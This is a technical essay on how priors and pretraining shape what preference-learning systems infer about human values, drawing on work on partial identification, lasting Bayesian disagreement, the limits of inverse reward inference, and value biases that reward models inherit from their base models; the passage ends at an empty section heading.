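Moon and Schorfheide calculated how fast a posterior approaches the conditional prior. Take any statement about the person's values, such as "speed matters more to her than privacy", and let H(φ) be its prior probability given φ. Let φ̂ₙ be the value of φ that makes the first n observations most probable. Under standard regularity conditions, and if H changes at most in proportion to φ, there is a constant M such that for all large enough n

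| P(statement | D) − H(φ̂ₙ) | ≤ M/√n

Learner C initially assigns a probability of 76% to the statement about speed. That probability would fall to 9.7% if the sum of the weights were known to be exactly 3. After 100 ratings that average 3, it is 10.2%, so the limit is already a good approximation.

The condition on H excludes statements such as "the sum is above 3", whose conditional probability jumps from 0 to 1 at 3. These don't need the conditional prior, because the feedback settles them unless the true sum is exactly 3. For the entire distribution, the *Supplement to Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2012) proves that the total variation distance between the posterior and the conditional prior at φ̂ₙ converges to zero in probability.

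The error that shrinks like 1/√n is the distance to the conditional prior, not to the truth. As ratings accumulate, learner C becomes more certain of the sum, and its opinion about the difference settles on what its prior implies given that sum. In this respect, more data make the choice of prior easier to see, because less of the uncertainty comes from other sources.

This also affects how to read a learner's stated uncertainty. Once the sum is known to be 3, learner A gives a 90% chance that the speed weight lies between 0.84 and 3.16, and learner B gives the same chance that it lies between −0.16 and 2.16. Every speed weight fits the ratings equally well if the privacy weight makes up the difference, so A's interval leaves out 0.5 only because it was unlikely under A's prior. Moon and Schorfheide prove that Bayesian intervals can lie strictly inside the identified set in this way, however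 much data there are, whereas a classical confidence set has to cover the whole identified set and a little more. In the published version of their paper (2012), they therefore recommend reporting an estimate of the identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside any Bayesian interval.

Designers seldom choose a conditional prior directly, and a prior on the weights that looks neutral can imply a strong conditional prior. Suppose one designer treats all values of both weights between 0.01 and 10 as equally likely. Another uses the same range but treats all values of the logarithm as equally likely, so that a weight between 0.01 and 0.1 is as probable as one between 1 and 10. Both priors might pass for uninformative, but once the ratings have fixed the sum at 3, the first gives a 19% chance that one weight makes up more than 90% of the total, and the second gives 61%.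 Moon and Schorfheide warn about this effect of changing the scale of measurement, and call controlling the shape of the conditional prior the main challenge for Bayesians in such problems.

Data can sometimes narrow the possibilities considerably even when they don't identify the parameters. If the weights can't be negative and their sum turns out to be 0.2, the learner knows that both are small, whatever else its prior contains. Gustafson reports that in the medical problems he had studied, the limiting posteriors were on balance narrower than one might expect from models that don't identify their parameters. Moon and Schorfheide found something similar in a simulated game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. When the market can support either firm alone but not both, their model doesn't determine which one enters, so the data only put bounds on the firms' profits. They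 tried three priors for how that choice is made. With 50 observations, uncertainty about how often each outcome occurs still mattered more than which of the three priors they used. With 1,000, the posterior had concentrated near the identified set, which was far narrower than the priors for the profits.

### When feedback is weak instead of absent

In practice, the options in a pair are more often nearly matched on some feature than exactly matched. Suppose the pairs differ only in privacy, by the same amount Δx each time. The privacy weight w has a bell-curve prior with mean m and variance 1, and the ratings equal w·Δx plus noise with variance 1. For bell curves, *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance, adds up. The prior contributes a precision of 1 and each rating contributes Δx². The posterior average is the average of the two sources, weighted by precision:

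posterior average = (m + nΔx²·ŵ) / (1 + nΔx²)

where ŵ is the average rating divided by Δx, the estimate one would make from the ratings alone. The *prior weight*, the fraction of the posterior average that still comes from the prior average, is therefore

prior weight = 1 / (1 + nΔx²)

| Difference in privacy within each pair, Δx | Prior weight after 99 ratings | Prior weight after 10,000 ratings | Ratings needed to reach 1% |
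|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 99 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 1% | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 990,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | never |

If Δx varies from pair to pair, the sum of the squared differences replaces nΔx². A single pair that differs by 1 therefore contributes as much as 10,000 pairs that differ by 0.01.

The prior weight is also the fraction of an initial disagreement that remains. Suppose two teams use prior averages of 0.5 and 3 for the privacy weight, and both collect the same 10,000 ratings with Δx = 0.01. Their estimates then differ by 1.25, half the original gap of 2.5. This changes the predicted rating by only about 0.01 for pairs like those in the data, but it changes the estimated value by 5 for a service four units less private than the usual one.

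A vaguer prior has a lower prior weight. In general, with prior variance v and noise variance σ²,

prior weight = 1 / (1 + nvΔx²/σ²)

With 99 ratings and Δx = 0.01, raising v from 1 to 100 cuts the prior weight from 99% to 50%. But the posterior then has a standard deviation of about 7, which leaves it very uncertain whether the person values privacy or dislikes it. The vaguer prior adds no evidence, but it lets the learner's uncertainty reflect the lack of evidence, which a confident prior would hide.

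Learners A and B can be in the same position. Suppose their pairs are nearly matched, with half at Δx = (1.01, 0.99) and half at (0.99, 1.01). The ratings now carry a little information about w₁ − w₂. Its prior variance is 2, so its prior weight after n ratings is 1/(1 + 0.0002n). After 1,000 ratings, the prior weight is 83%, and the learners' estimates for the choice between speed and privacy still differ by 1.67 instead of 2. They need 495,000 ratings to reduce the prior weight to 1%.

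### "Never" and "not within any realistic budget"

A prior's influence lasts forever only when the value is unidentified. With Δx = 0, the influence never shrinks, however much of the same feedback a developer collects. With Δx = 0.01, the value is weakly identified and the influence shrinks towards zero, but half of it remains after 10,000 ratings. Saying that this influence lasts "indefinitely" can only mean that it lasts longer than anyone will go on collecting feedback, and whether that is true depends on the budget.

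The blog post *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022) questions whether any strict definition of identification is useful here. With a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1, "everything's a little bit identified", and with finite data nothing is completely identified. The post suggests developing quantitative tools to assess the role of the prior instead. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), on the same blog, shows how a definition can fail if it calls a quantity weakly identified when it would become unidentified as the prior grew infinitely wide. A probability between 0 and 1 can't have an infinitely wide prior, so its posterior may look well behaved even when it only copies the prior.

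This advice is sound for a fixed data set, since prior weights of 99% and 100% have nearly the same consequences. But the difference matters when a developer is deciding whether to collect more data, because more ratings of the same kind will eventually help if the prior weight is 99% but not if it is 100%.

Early gains in precision can be misleading about whether a weight is identified. Over the first 100 ratings of exactly matched pairs, the precision of learner A's speed weight rises from 1 to 1.99, while in the privacy example with Δx = 0.01, the precision of the weight rises only from 1 to 1.01. After a million ratings, the precision of A's speed weight is still just under 2, because the ratings never separate it from the privacy weight, while the precision in the privacy example has reached 101. Koop and colleagues test for this difference by simulating larger and larger data sets from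 the model and checking whether the precision keeps growing in proportion to the amount of data, as it does for an identified quantity, or grows more slowly.

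## Allowing for uncertainty about what the feedback means

The calculations so far assumed that the assistant knows how a person's values produce her ratings. In practice it has to guess that too. To account for this uncertainty, it needs a *joint prior*, which gives a probability to every combination of values and feedback model. The feedback may then rule out some combinations without determining the values and the feedback model separately.

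Suppose the person notices only part of the privacy difference between two options when she rates them. The feedback model becomes

rating = w₁·Δx₁ + a·w₂·Δx₂ + noise

where a is the share she notices. Endless ratings can reveal w₁ and the product a·w₂, but not a and w₂ separately. Say they show that w₁ = 1 and a·w₂ = 0.5. She may notice everything and care little about privacy (a = 1, w₂ = 0.5), or notice a quarter of it and care a good deal (a = ¼, w₂ = 2).

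Two teams consider only these values of a and w₂. Both initially treat the two weights as equally likely and attention as independent of the weight. One team gives full attention a probability of 80%, so its average for w₂ ends up at 0.8. The other gives it 40% and ends up at 1.4. By then, their forecasts of her ratings are identical. But when offered a service that is one unit faster and one unit less private, the first team's assistant calculates a gain of 0.2 and accepts, while the second team's calculates a loss of 0.4 and refuses. As in the previous section, the decision depends on a conditional prior, but here it depends on an opinion about how people fill in ratings, which the teams may not have thought of as a prior over values.

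Pairwise comparisons have a similar ambiguity. If β measures how reliably a person picks the better option, her choices depend only on β multiplied by the weights, so weights of (2, 1) with β = 1 and weights of (4, 2) with β = ½ predict the same choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, lists this trade-off between the scale of the rewards and the scale of the noise. It also warns that a learned reward can partly reflect a person's beliefs and constraints when the model leaves out part of her situation. Not knowing the scale of the rewards is harmless for an assistant that serves one person, but it matters once a system weighs one person's gain against another's loss.

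### An approval rate that two learners read differently

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies this problem in general. Two people watch the same endless series of signals about a hidden state. Given the state, the signals are independent draws with fixed frequencies, but neither person knows them. Each has a prior over the states and, for each state, a density over the possible frequencies. In the standard model of learning, each person is instead certain of the frequencies.

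In a small case, an option is good or bad, equally likely beforehand. People approve it at a rate r if it is good and 1 − r if it is bad, and the learner's density for r is f. After endless feedback, the approval rate settles at 60%. Only two explanations remain: the option is good and r = 0.6, or it is bad and r = 0.4. The odds that it is good are therefore

[½ × f(0.6)] / [½ × f(0.4)] = f(0.6) / f(0.4)

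More feedback can't change these odds, because it can only confirm the 60%.

Suppose one learner is 90% sure that people approve good options more often than bad ones, and has no further opinion about r. Its density for r is 1.8 above ½ and 0.2 below, a ratio of 9, so it ends up 90% sure that the option is good. Another learner is only 75% sure of this about people. Its densities are 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3, so it ends up 75% sure that the option is good. Both learners started at 50%, so the same evidence moved them apart, and they stay apart for ever.

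The two learners' predictions never differed. Averaged over good and bad options, each learner's density for the long-run approval rate is 1 everywhere, since (1.8 + 0.2)/2 and (1.5 + 0.5)/2 are both 1. They therefore satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins theorem from the start. An approval rate of 95% would also leave them at 90% and 75%, because these densities depend only on whether the rate is above or below one half.

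*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the work, shows that agreement would be restored if both learners were certain that r is above ½. Then f(0.4) = 0, the odds become infinite, and both learn the truth even if they disagree about everything else to do with r. If their densities are positive everywhere, neither learns the truth for certain, and learners who share a density but start with different probabilities for the option disagree for ever.

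So agreement here comes from giving some possibilities a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can then raise. Suppose a learner is certain that r is exactly 0.75. Each approval multiplies its odds by 3 and each disapproval divides them by 3, so 60 approvals in 100 ratings multiply the odds by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Yet this learner considers a long-run approval rate of 60% impossible, so it attributes the discrepancy to chance, however many ratings arrive. Acemoglu and colleagues think people sensibly reconsider what the evidence means instead. For example, someone who finds radioactive residue at three sites might suspect a secret weapons programme, but would suspect a faulty instrument after finding it at every site in the country.

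### Very small uncertainty

A 10% chance that people disapprove of good options is high for most kinds of feedback. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that lasting disagreement need not shrink as this uncertainty does. As each learner becomes surer of the frequencies, it becomes nearly certain that it will learn the truth itself. But for every standard model, there is some way of adding vanishingly small uncertainty that leaves both learners nearly certain of a lasting disagreement of a fixed size.

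Here is their construction with numbers added. One learner is 99% sure that r lies in a window 0.01 wide around 0.74, and another is equally sure that it lies in a window of the same width around 0.76. Each spreads its remaining 1% evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. The first learner starts with a probability of one third that the option is good, and the second starts with two thirds.

If the approval rate settles at 74%, the 74% learner's density is 99.01 at 0.74 and 0.01 at 0.26, so its odds that the option is good rise 9,901-fold and it becomes 99.98% sure. The 76% learner's density is 0.01 at both 0.74 and 0.26, so it concludes that the approvals carry no information and returns to its initial probability of two thirds. At 76% the roles are reversed, and at a rate outside every window both learners keep their initial probabilities. The gap between their probabilities is never below about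 a third. Narrowing the windows, reducing the 1% or moving the expected rates closer together doesn't change this, provided that the windows don't overlap.

The disagreement also takes a long time to appear. If exactly 74% of ratings are approvals, the 76% learner is about 99% sure that the option is good after 5,000 ratings, within one percentage point of the 74% learner. It needs more data to tell 74% from 76%, and after 20,000 ratings its confidence is back at 67%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, if the uncertainty is small enough, learners who would agree under the standard model stay close together for any chosen length of time before they diverge. A developer who compares two systems during that period would find no problem.

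The construction is somewhat artificial, because each learner treats an unexpected approval rate as no evidence. Most people would take 74% approval as evidence that an option is good even if they had expected 76%. If a higher approval rate can never count against the option, the learners can still fail to agree with a probability that does not vanish, though no longer with near certainty.

For smoother kinds of uncertainty, the answer depends on how fast the tails of the density fall away from the expected rate. Suppose one learner expects r to be about 0.9, another expects about 0.6, and the approval rate settles at 90%. For the learner that expected 0.6, either the option is good and r is 0.9, which is 0.3 from the rate it expected, or the option is bad and r is 0.1, which is 0.5 away. If g is the learner's density for errors of a given size, its odds that the option is good are g(0.3)/g(0.5).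 The table gives the learner's final probability that the option is good for a bell curve and for a fat-tailed curve, the t-distribution with one degree of freedom.

| Scale of the uncertainty about r | Bell curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 72% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 73% |
| towards 0 | 100% | 73.5% |

With the bell curve, an error of 0.5 becomes vanishingly unlikely compared with one of 0.3 as the scale shrinks, so this learner also becomes certain. With the fat-tailed curve, the density of large errors falls like 1/error², so the ratio tends to only (0.5/0.3)², or about 2.8, as the scale shrinks. The exponential distribution behaves like the bell curve, and the Pareto distribution like the fat-tailed one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for densities that scale down in this way. More generally, when the learners' likelihood ratios converge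 smoothly enough, the learners still come to agree if and only if each would treat the rate the other expects as overwhelming evidence for the same state.

A designer who is unsure how far off the expected rate might be already has a fat-tailed curve, because averaging bell curves over an unknown variance produces a t-distribution. The lasting disagreement is small, however, if the learners expect similar rates. With expectations of 0.75 and 0.73 and the same fat-tailed curve, the surprised learner ends up at 99.8%. Two teams are therefore most at risk from this effect when they hold substantially different views of how people give feedback.

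### Preferences and planning

In the approval example, the learner is unsure about a single number. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider a learner that knows nothing about how a person's values lead to her behaviour. They describe the person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all her skill, bias and confusion. The learner knows her policy π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π.

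Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one planner ignores its input and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any values. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that for any policy an assistant might follow, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Watching the person in more environments removes much of the ambiguity when the planner is known, but it doesn't help in general, because the learner already knows what she would do.

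The most troubling alternative reverses both the reward and the person's rationality. A fully rational agent with reward R behaves exactly like an anti-rational agent with reward −R, one that always does what is worst by its own standards. The same reversal is possible when choices are noisy. A person with weights (2, 1) and β = 1 makes the same choices with the same frequencies as one with weights (−2, −1) and β = −1. The second person wants errands done slowly and her details passed around, but reliably picks the option she likes less. An assistant that believed it was helping the second person, and planned competently on her behalf, would look for the slowest plumber and the booking site that protected her details least.

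A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this doesn't single out the true one. They start with three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise;
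- the second pair with both parts negated.

Any program for a pair that fits the behaviour becomes a program for π once we add a short step that applies the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. So if the programming language can express these operations briefly, each degenerate pair has a program at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Similarly, adding two minus signs to a program for (p, R) gives a program for (−p, −R).

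Even a small difference in program length can matter in a prior. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, a difference of 10 bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter program, and no behaviour will ever change those odds. But we have no reason to expect the difference to favour the person's real values. For example, a program that searches for the smallest number in a list is as short as one that searches for the largest.

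Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would call reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify every bias in detail, for example why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even within one person.

This part of the argument is weaker. A pair of planner and reward can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate equally complex behaviour. If something like goals and a flawed procedure for pursuing them really does produce what a person does, a description of the two might be the shortest program, and the degenerate pairs would be a little longer. This objection doesn't apply to the reversed pair, since its length doesn't depend on the conjecture. Inserting two minus signs that cancel into a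 physical theory would be harmless, because engineers use the theory's predictions and these stay the same. But a value-learning system keeps the reward and replaces the planner with a better one, so it depends on having divided the two correctly.

### What could separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. In a Bayesian learner, they are part of the joint prior.

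Even the weak assumption that people choose what they prefer more often than not rules out the reversed person, just as certainty that r exceeds ½ settles the approval example. The learner need not be certain. If it thinks f(0.4) is a thousandth of f(0.6), it ends up 99.9% sure that the option is good, which is enough for many decisions. But that ratio comes from the designer, and ratings never test it. The assumption also doesn't help with the person who may be either inattentive or indifferent to privacy, because she isn't perverse on either reading.

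Stronger assumptions let a learner infer more from feedback, but they can be wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews results showing that a learner that wrongly assumes noisy rationality will find the right optimal policies from unlimited data only if the person's most frequent actions are the optimal ones. It also reports that in tasks with continuous actions, even a tiny error in the behaviour model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong decision model still yields a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own. A developer therefore can't count on the calculation to fail when the assumption is false.

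Another reply is that psychologists already know a lot about human error. Researchers have built learners that allow for hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, false beliefs and limited planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests one such method, which infers how heuristics direct a person's attention while she plans. It reliably recovered the settings of three heuristics in simulated agents, across 215 randomly chosen combinations of those settings. But the method received the agents' rewards in advance. The privacy example requires inferring attention and rewards together, which remains future work, as does validating the method on people in more tasks.

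A more direct approach also relies on knowing the reward in advance. If people perform tasks whose reward the experimenter has set, the experimenter can infer the planner from their behaviour. For instance, the assistant's developers could have the person play a game for points. If she picks the better of two options 88% of the time when they differ by one point, then β is positive, at about 2. The developers can use this value to interpret her choices about errands, as long as she is as careful with errands as she is in the game.

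Schwarzer and colleagues test a version that skips the planner. They train a neural network to map behaviour directly to rewards, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. With enough data, the method approaches the best possible Bayesian estimate. It scored close to the maximum on an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour, and in simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. This is good evidence that a learner need not assume rationality when it has labelled examples. But the guarantee requires the same kind of behaviour in training and in use, and someone must supply the true rewards. An experimenter can decide what a robot's target is worth, but not how much a person values her privacy. To extend the method to such values, a developer has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes about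 them as they do in tasks with known rewards.

Adding a different kind of feedback can help where more of the same kind can't. In the approval example, suppose the share of customers who book the option again also tends to be above one half for good options and below it for bad ones, and each learner treats this signal as equally reliable as approvals. If both rates settle above one half, the 90% learner's odds become 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8%, and the 75% learner's become 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. Each further kind of feedback multiplies the odds again, but only if the reasons it might mislead are independent of the others. People who approve a bad service because they don't understand what it does with their data will probably book it again too. The labelled failures and the preferences between flawed demonstrations that Schwarzer and colleagues discuss are useful additions, provided the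 labellers don't share the demonstrators' mistakes.

Developers can also change the situation in which people choose. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) analyses users with a confirmation bias, whose existing beliefs distort how they take in evidence. Observed choices alone never separate such a bias from the user's preferences, but adding a block of trials with the reward set to zero does, because differences in reward can't explain patterns in those choices. The proof covers biases that depend on the user's beliefs, so the developer still has to know what sort of bias to look for. A simpler intervention for the person who may overlook privacy would be to state the privacy difference prominently beside each pair. If she then notices all of it, a is 1 and her ratings reveal w₂.

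Armstrong and Mindermann suggest another kind of evidence, the way a person arrives at a choice. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. She is rational in both cases, but her reward in one is exactly the negative of her reward in the other. An observer who could see whether she was calculating from the cards or reading Bob's face could tell the two cases apart. With a computer program, that might mean reading the variable names and trusting that they are accurate, but a brain has no such labels.

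## Measuring the influence of pretraining in trained reward models

The errand assistant's designer wrote down its prior as a formula. A neural reward model has no such formula, because its developers never assign probabilities to possible human values. They start with a language model that has already learned to predict a vast amount of text, in a stage called *pretraining*, and has usually had some training in following instructions. They replace its output layer, which scores every item in the vocabulary as a possible next word, with a layer that produces a single number, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes. They then use the Bradley–Terry formula to adjust the network until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the answers people rejected.

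Still, a network with billions of adjustable numbers can fit tens of thousands of comparisons in countless ways. Which one it learns depends partly on the pretrained network that training starts from.

The errand assistant shows how a starting point can do a prior's work. Suppose it learned by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, instead of by Bayes' rule. After each rating it would adjust its weights a little to reduce the error:

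new w = old w + η × (rating − predicted rating) × Δx

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. If every pair has Δx = (1, 1), each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount. With ratings that average 3, an assistant that starts at (1, 0) ends near (2, 1), and one that starts at (0, 1) ends near (1, 2). Learners A and B, whose prior averages were these starting points, reached the same answers by Bayes' rule. To imitate learner C, who ended near (1.1, 1.9), an assistant that starts at (1, 0) would have to adjust its privacy weight 19 times as fast as its speed weight. So the starting point corresponds to the prior's average, and the relative speed at which training changes the weights corresponds to the prior's variances.

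### Fine-tuning with a penalty

Pretraining also enters at a later stage, and there the correspondence with a prior is exact. Once developers have a reward model, they use it to fine-tune a language model. If they maximised the reward alone, the best solution would be a model that always produced the single highest-scoring answer. The usual recipe therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the *base model*, which is the language model as it was before this stage. Developers look for the model π that maximises

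E_π[r(y)] − λ·KL(π, π₀)

where r(y) is the reward of answer y, E_π is the average over the answers that π produces, π₀ is the base model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the same answers. It is 0 if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes λ ln Z − λ·KL(π, π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π = π*.

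*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the optimal policy follows from Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/λ) as the evidence, where r(y) is the reward for answer y and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the base model is asked for the best thing in the world and answers "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 20% of the time, and the reward for "freedom" is higher by 1. The odds of "love" against "freedom" then fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1 if λ = 1, and to about 0.41 to 1 if λ = 0.5. An answer to which the base model gives probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, which is the problem Cromwell's rule is meant to avoid.

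However, this is a prior over answers, not over values, and more feedback doesn't reduce its influence. Collecting ten times as many comparisons may make r more accurate, but the base model's probabilities still multiply exp(r(y)/λ). Only a smaller λ or larger differences in reward would weaken the prior's influence. Korbak and colleagues also take the reward model as given and call their Bayesian account preliminary. For example, it doesn't yet explain why the average reward in experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model.

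### Why training a reward model isn't Bayesian updating

The exact formula applies to the language model. Reward model training usually has no such penalty, and how much the starting point still influences the trained model depends on more than the evidence.

In the earlier case, the options in every pair differ by only 0.01 in privacy. With a learning rate of 0.1, each rating moves the privacy weight 1/100,000 of the way from its current value to the value that the ratings imply. After 10,000 ratings, 90% of the starting value remains, whereas the Bayesian learner's prior weight was 50% at that point. If the developer goes through the same ratings nine more times, the remaining share falls to 37%, even though there is no new evidence and Bayes' rule would count each rating only once.

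If two reward models with different pretraining still disagree after the same preference training, there are at least two possible reasons, and the final gap alone can't distinguish them. The comparisons may carry no information about the matter in dispute, in which case the value is unidentified and more of the same data won't help. Or they may carry some information, but the training was too short, too conservative or too small to use it.

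### Pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained each model as a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

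The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new answers, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. (Random picks would differ 94% of the time.) The answers a reward model scored highest also got lower scores from models with a different pretraining run than from models with the same one, and this gap remained at larger model sizes.

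The preference data left room for these models to disagree about new answers, and how they disagreed depended partly on accidents of pretraining. Some of these accidents, such as the random seed, are not a good reason for models to hold different values. Reward model training adds more randomness. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared one frozen Gemma network and the same data, with only their final layers trained separately. The models still scored benchmark items differently, by more than a constant offset. A difference between reward models built on two base models is therefore little evidence of pretraining's influence unless it is larger or more systematic than the differences between repeated runs on one base model.

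### Love, freedom and the choice of base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for systematic differences between families of base models. They built on a 2025 method called *exhaustive token search*, in which a reward model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question. Because the search tries every token instead of a sample, it always finds the highest-scoring one-token answer.

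The earlier work used two reward models, which one developer had trained on the same preferences, to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues took ten leading public reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, and they ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 54 prompts with small differences in wording, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computation on these prompts, they scored only words from two lists that psychologists had compiled and validated, instead of the whole vocabulary. One list covers both *agency*, the pursuit of one's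 own goals ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, relationships with others ("love", "friends").

As answers to the positive prompts, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. Both differences reversed for the negative prompts. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43, measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ranks followed bell curves, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random draw from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a great deal. The contrast is sharper at the very top of the ranking. For Gemma, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama, they included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so communion words were still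 more common.

The second list covers five moral themes. On positive prompts, words for authority and fairness ranked higher with Llama, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with Gemma. If these rankings reflected values, they should reverse when the question is about the worst thing. The ranking for care did, but those for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not. A model that scores a word higher as both the best thing and the worst thing may simply favour that word. The rankings for agency and communion did reverse, so they are better evidence.

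Public reward models also differ in their training data. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models may learn to reward the style of the language models that wrote their training examples, and widely used preference data sets contain a lot of text from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same bias in language models that had never served as reward models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 of the listed nouns, and found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

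They confirmed this by turning the fine-tuning formula round. Since fine-tuning multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(r(y)/λ), any two language models π₁ and π₂ define an implicit reward that would turn the first into the second:

r(y) = λ ln[π₂(y)/π₁(y)] + a constant

The log ratio alone can give large scores to tokens that neither model would ever produce. For example, a token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a trillion under the other has a log ratio of 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. To check this measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and those ten words scored highest.

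For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the method ranked "Freedom" first among about 85,500 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so it isn't limited to small models.

### Training on identical data

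A controlled experiment rules out differences in preference data as the explanation. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preferences, with the same settings, for two passes through the data. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and used it to score every token in its vocabulary.

In a run with 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few saved copies. The rankings of agency and communion words stabilised about a third of the way through, but the gap remained. As the models moved towards each other, "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, and "marriages" and "families" rose in the Llama-based one while "accuracy" fell. Christian and colleagues plotted these changes for only one prompt, the one about the greatest thing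 ever.

They also varied the amount and source of the data. The source made little difference, but the amount did.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower than at the start, still open |
| Llama and Gemma | about 100,000 or more | Largely gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | about 100,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, in models that another team trained | over 630,000 | Large |

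The Llama–Gemma result looks like slow learning. Adding more preference data closed the gap, which should not have happened if the data had no bearing on the balance between agency and communion. The runs with more data also had more training steps, so longer training could explain part of the effect. But in the 77,000-pair run the gap stayed open through some 6,000 further steps, which suggests that the extra pairs mattered more than the extra steps. However, adjusting a neural network for one comparison changes its scores everywhere, including for words that no comparison was about, so two networks can converge on a question that the feedback never addressed. Their agreement also doesn't show that they now match what people value.

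The reward model based on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. During the 77,000-pair run, its gap with the others didn't narrow and may have widened. The preference data might hardly constrain this leaning, Qwen's starting point might need far more data to overcome, or the training method could have held it back. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added numbers, so none of their models could change as freely as in full training. They describe the Qwen work as exploratory and say that enough data might still remove the bias.

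Rui Yang and colleagues trained the reward models behind the 630,000-pair figure in 2024, using more than 630,000 pairs and a *regulariser*, an extra term in the training objective. Their regulariser keeps the base model's original output layer and preserves the network's ability to generate text. It may well preserve the base model's leanings too, and nobody has run the same training without it for comparison. The gap therefore isn't good evidence that a difference would remain after training on 630,000 pairs without the regulariser.

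### Politeness in fine-tuned language models

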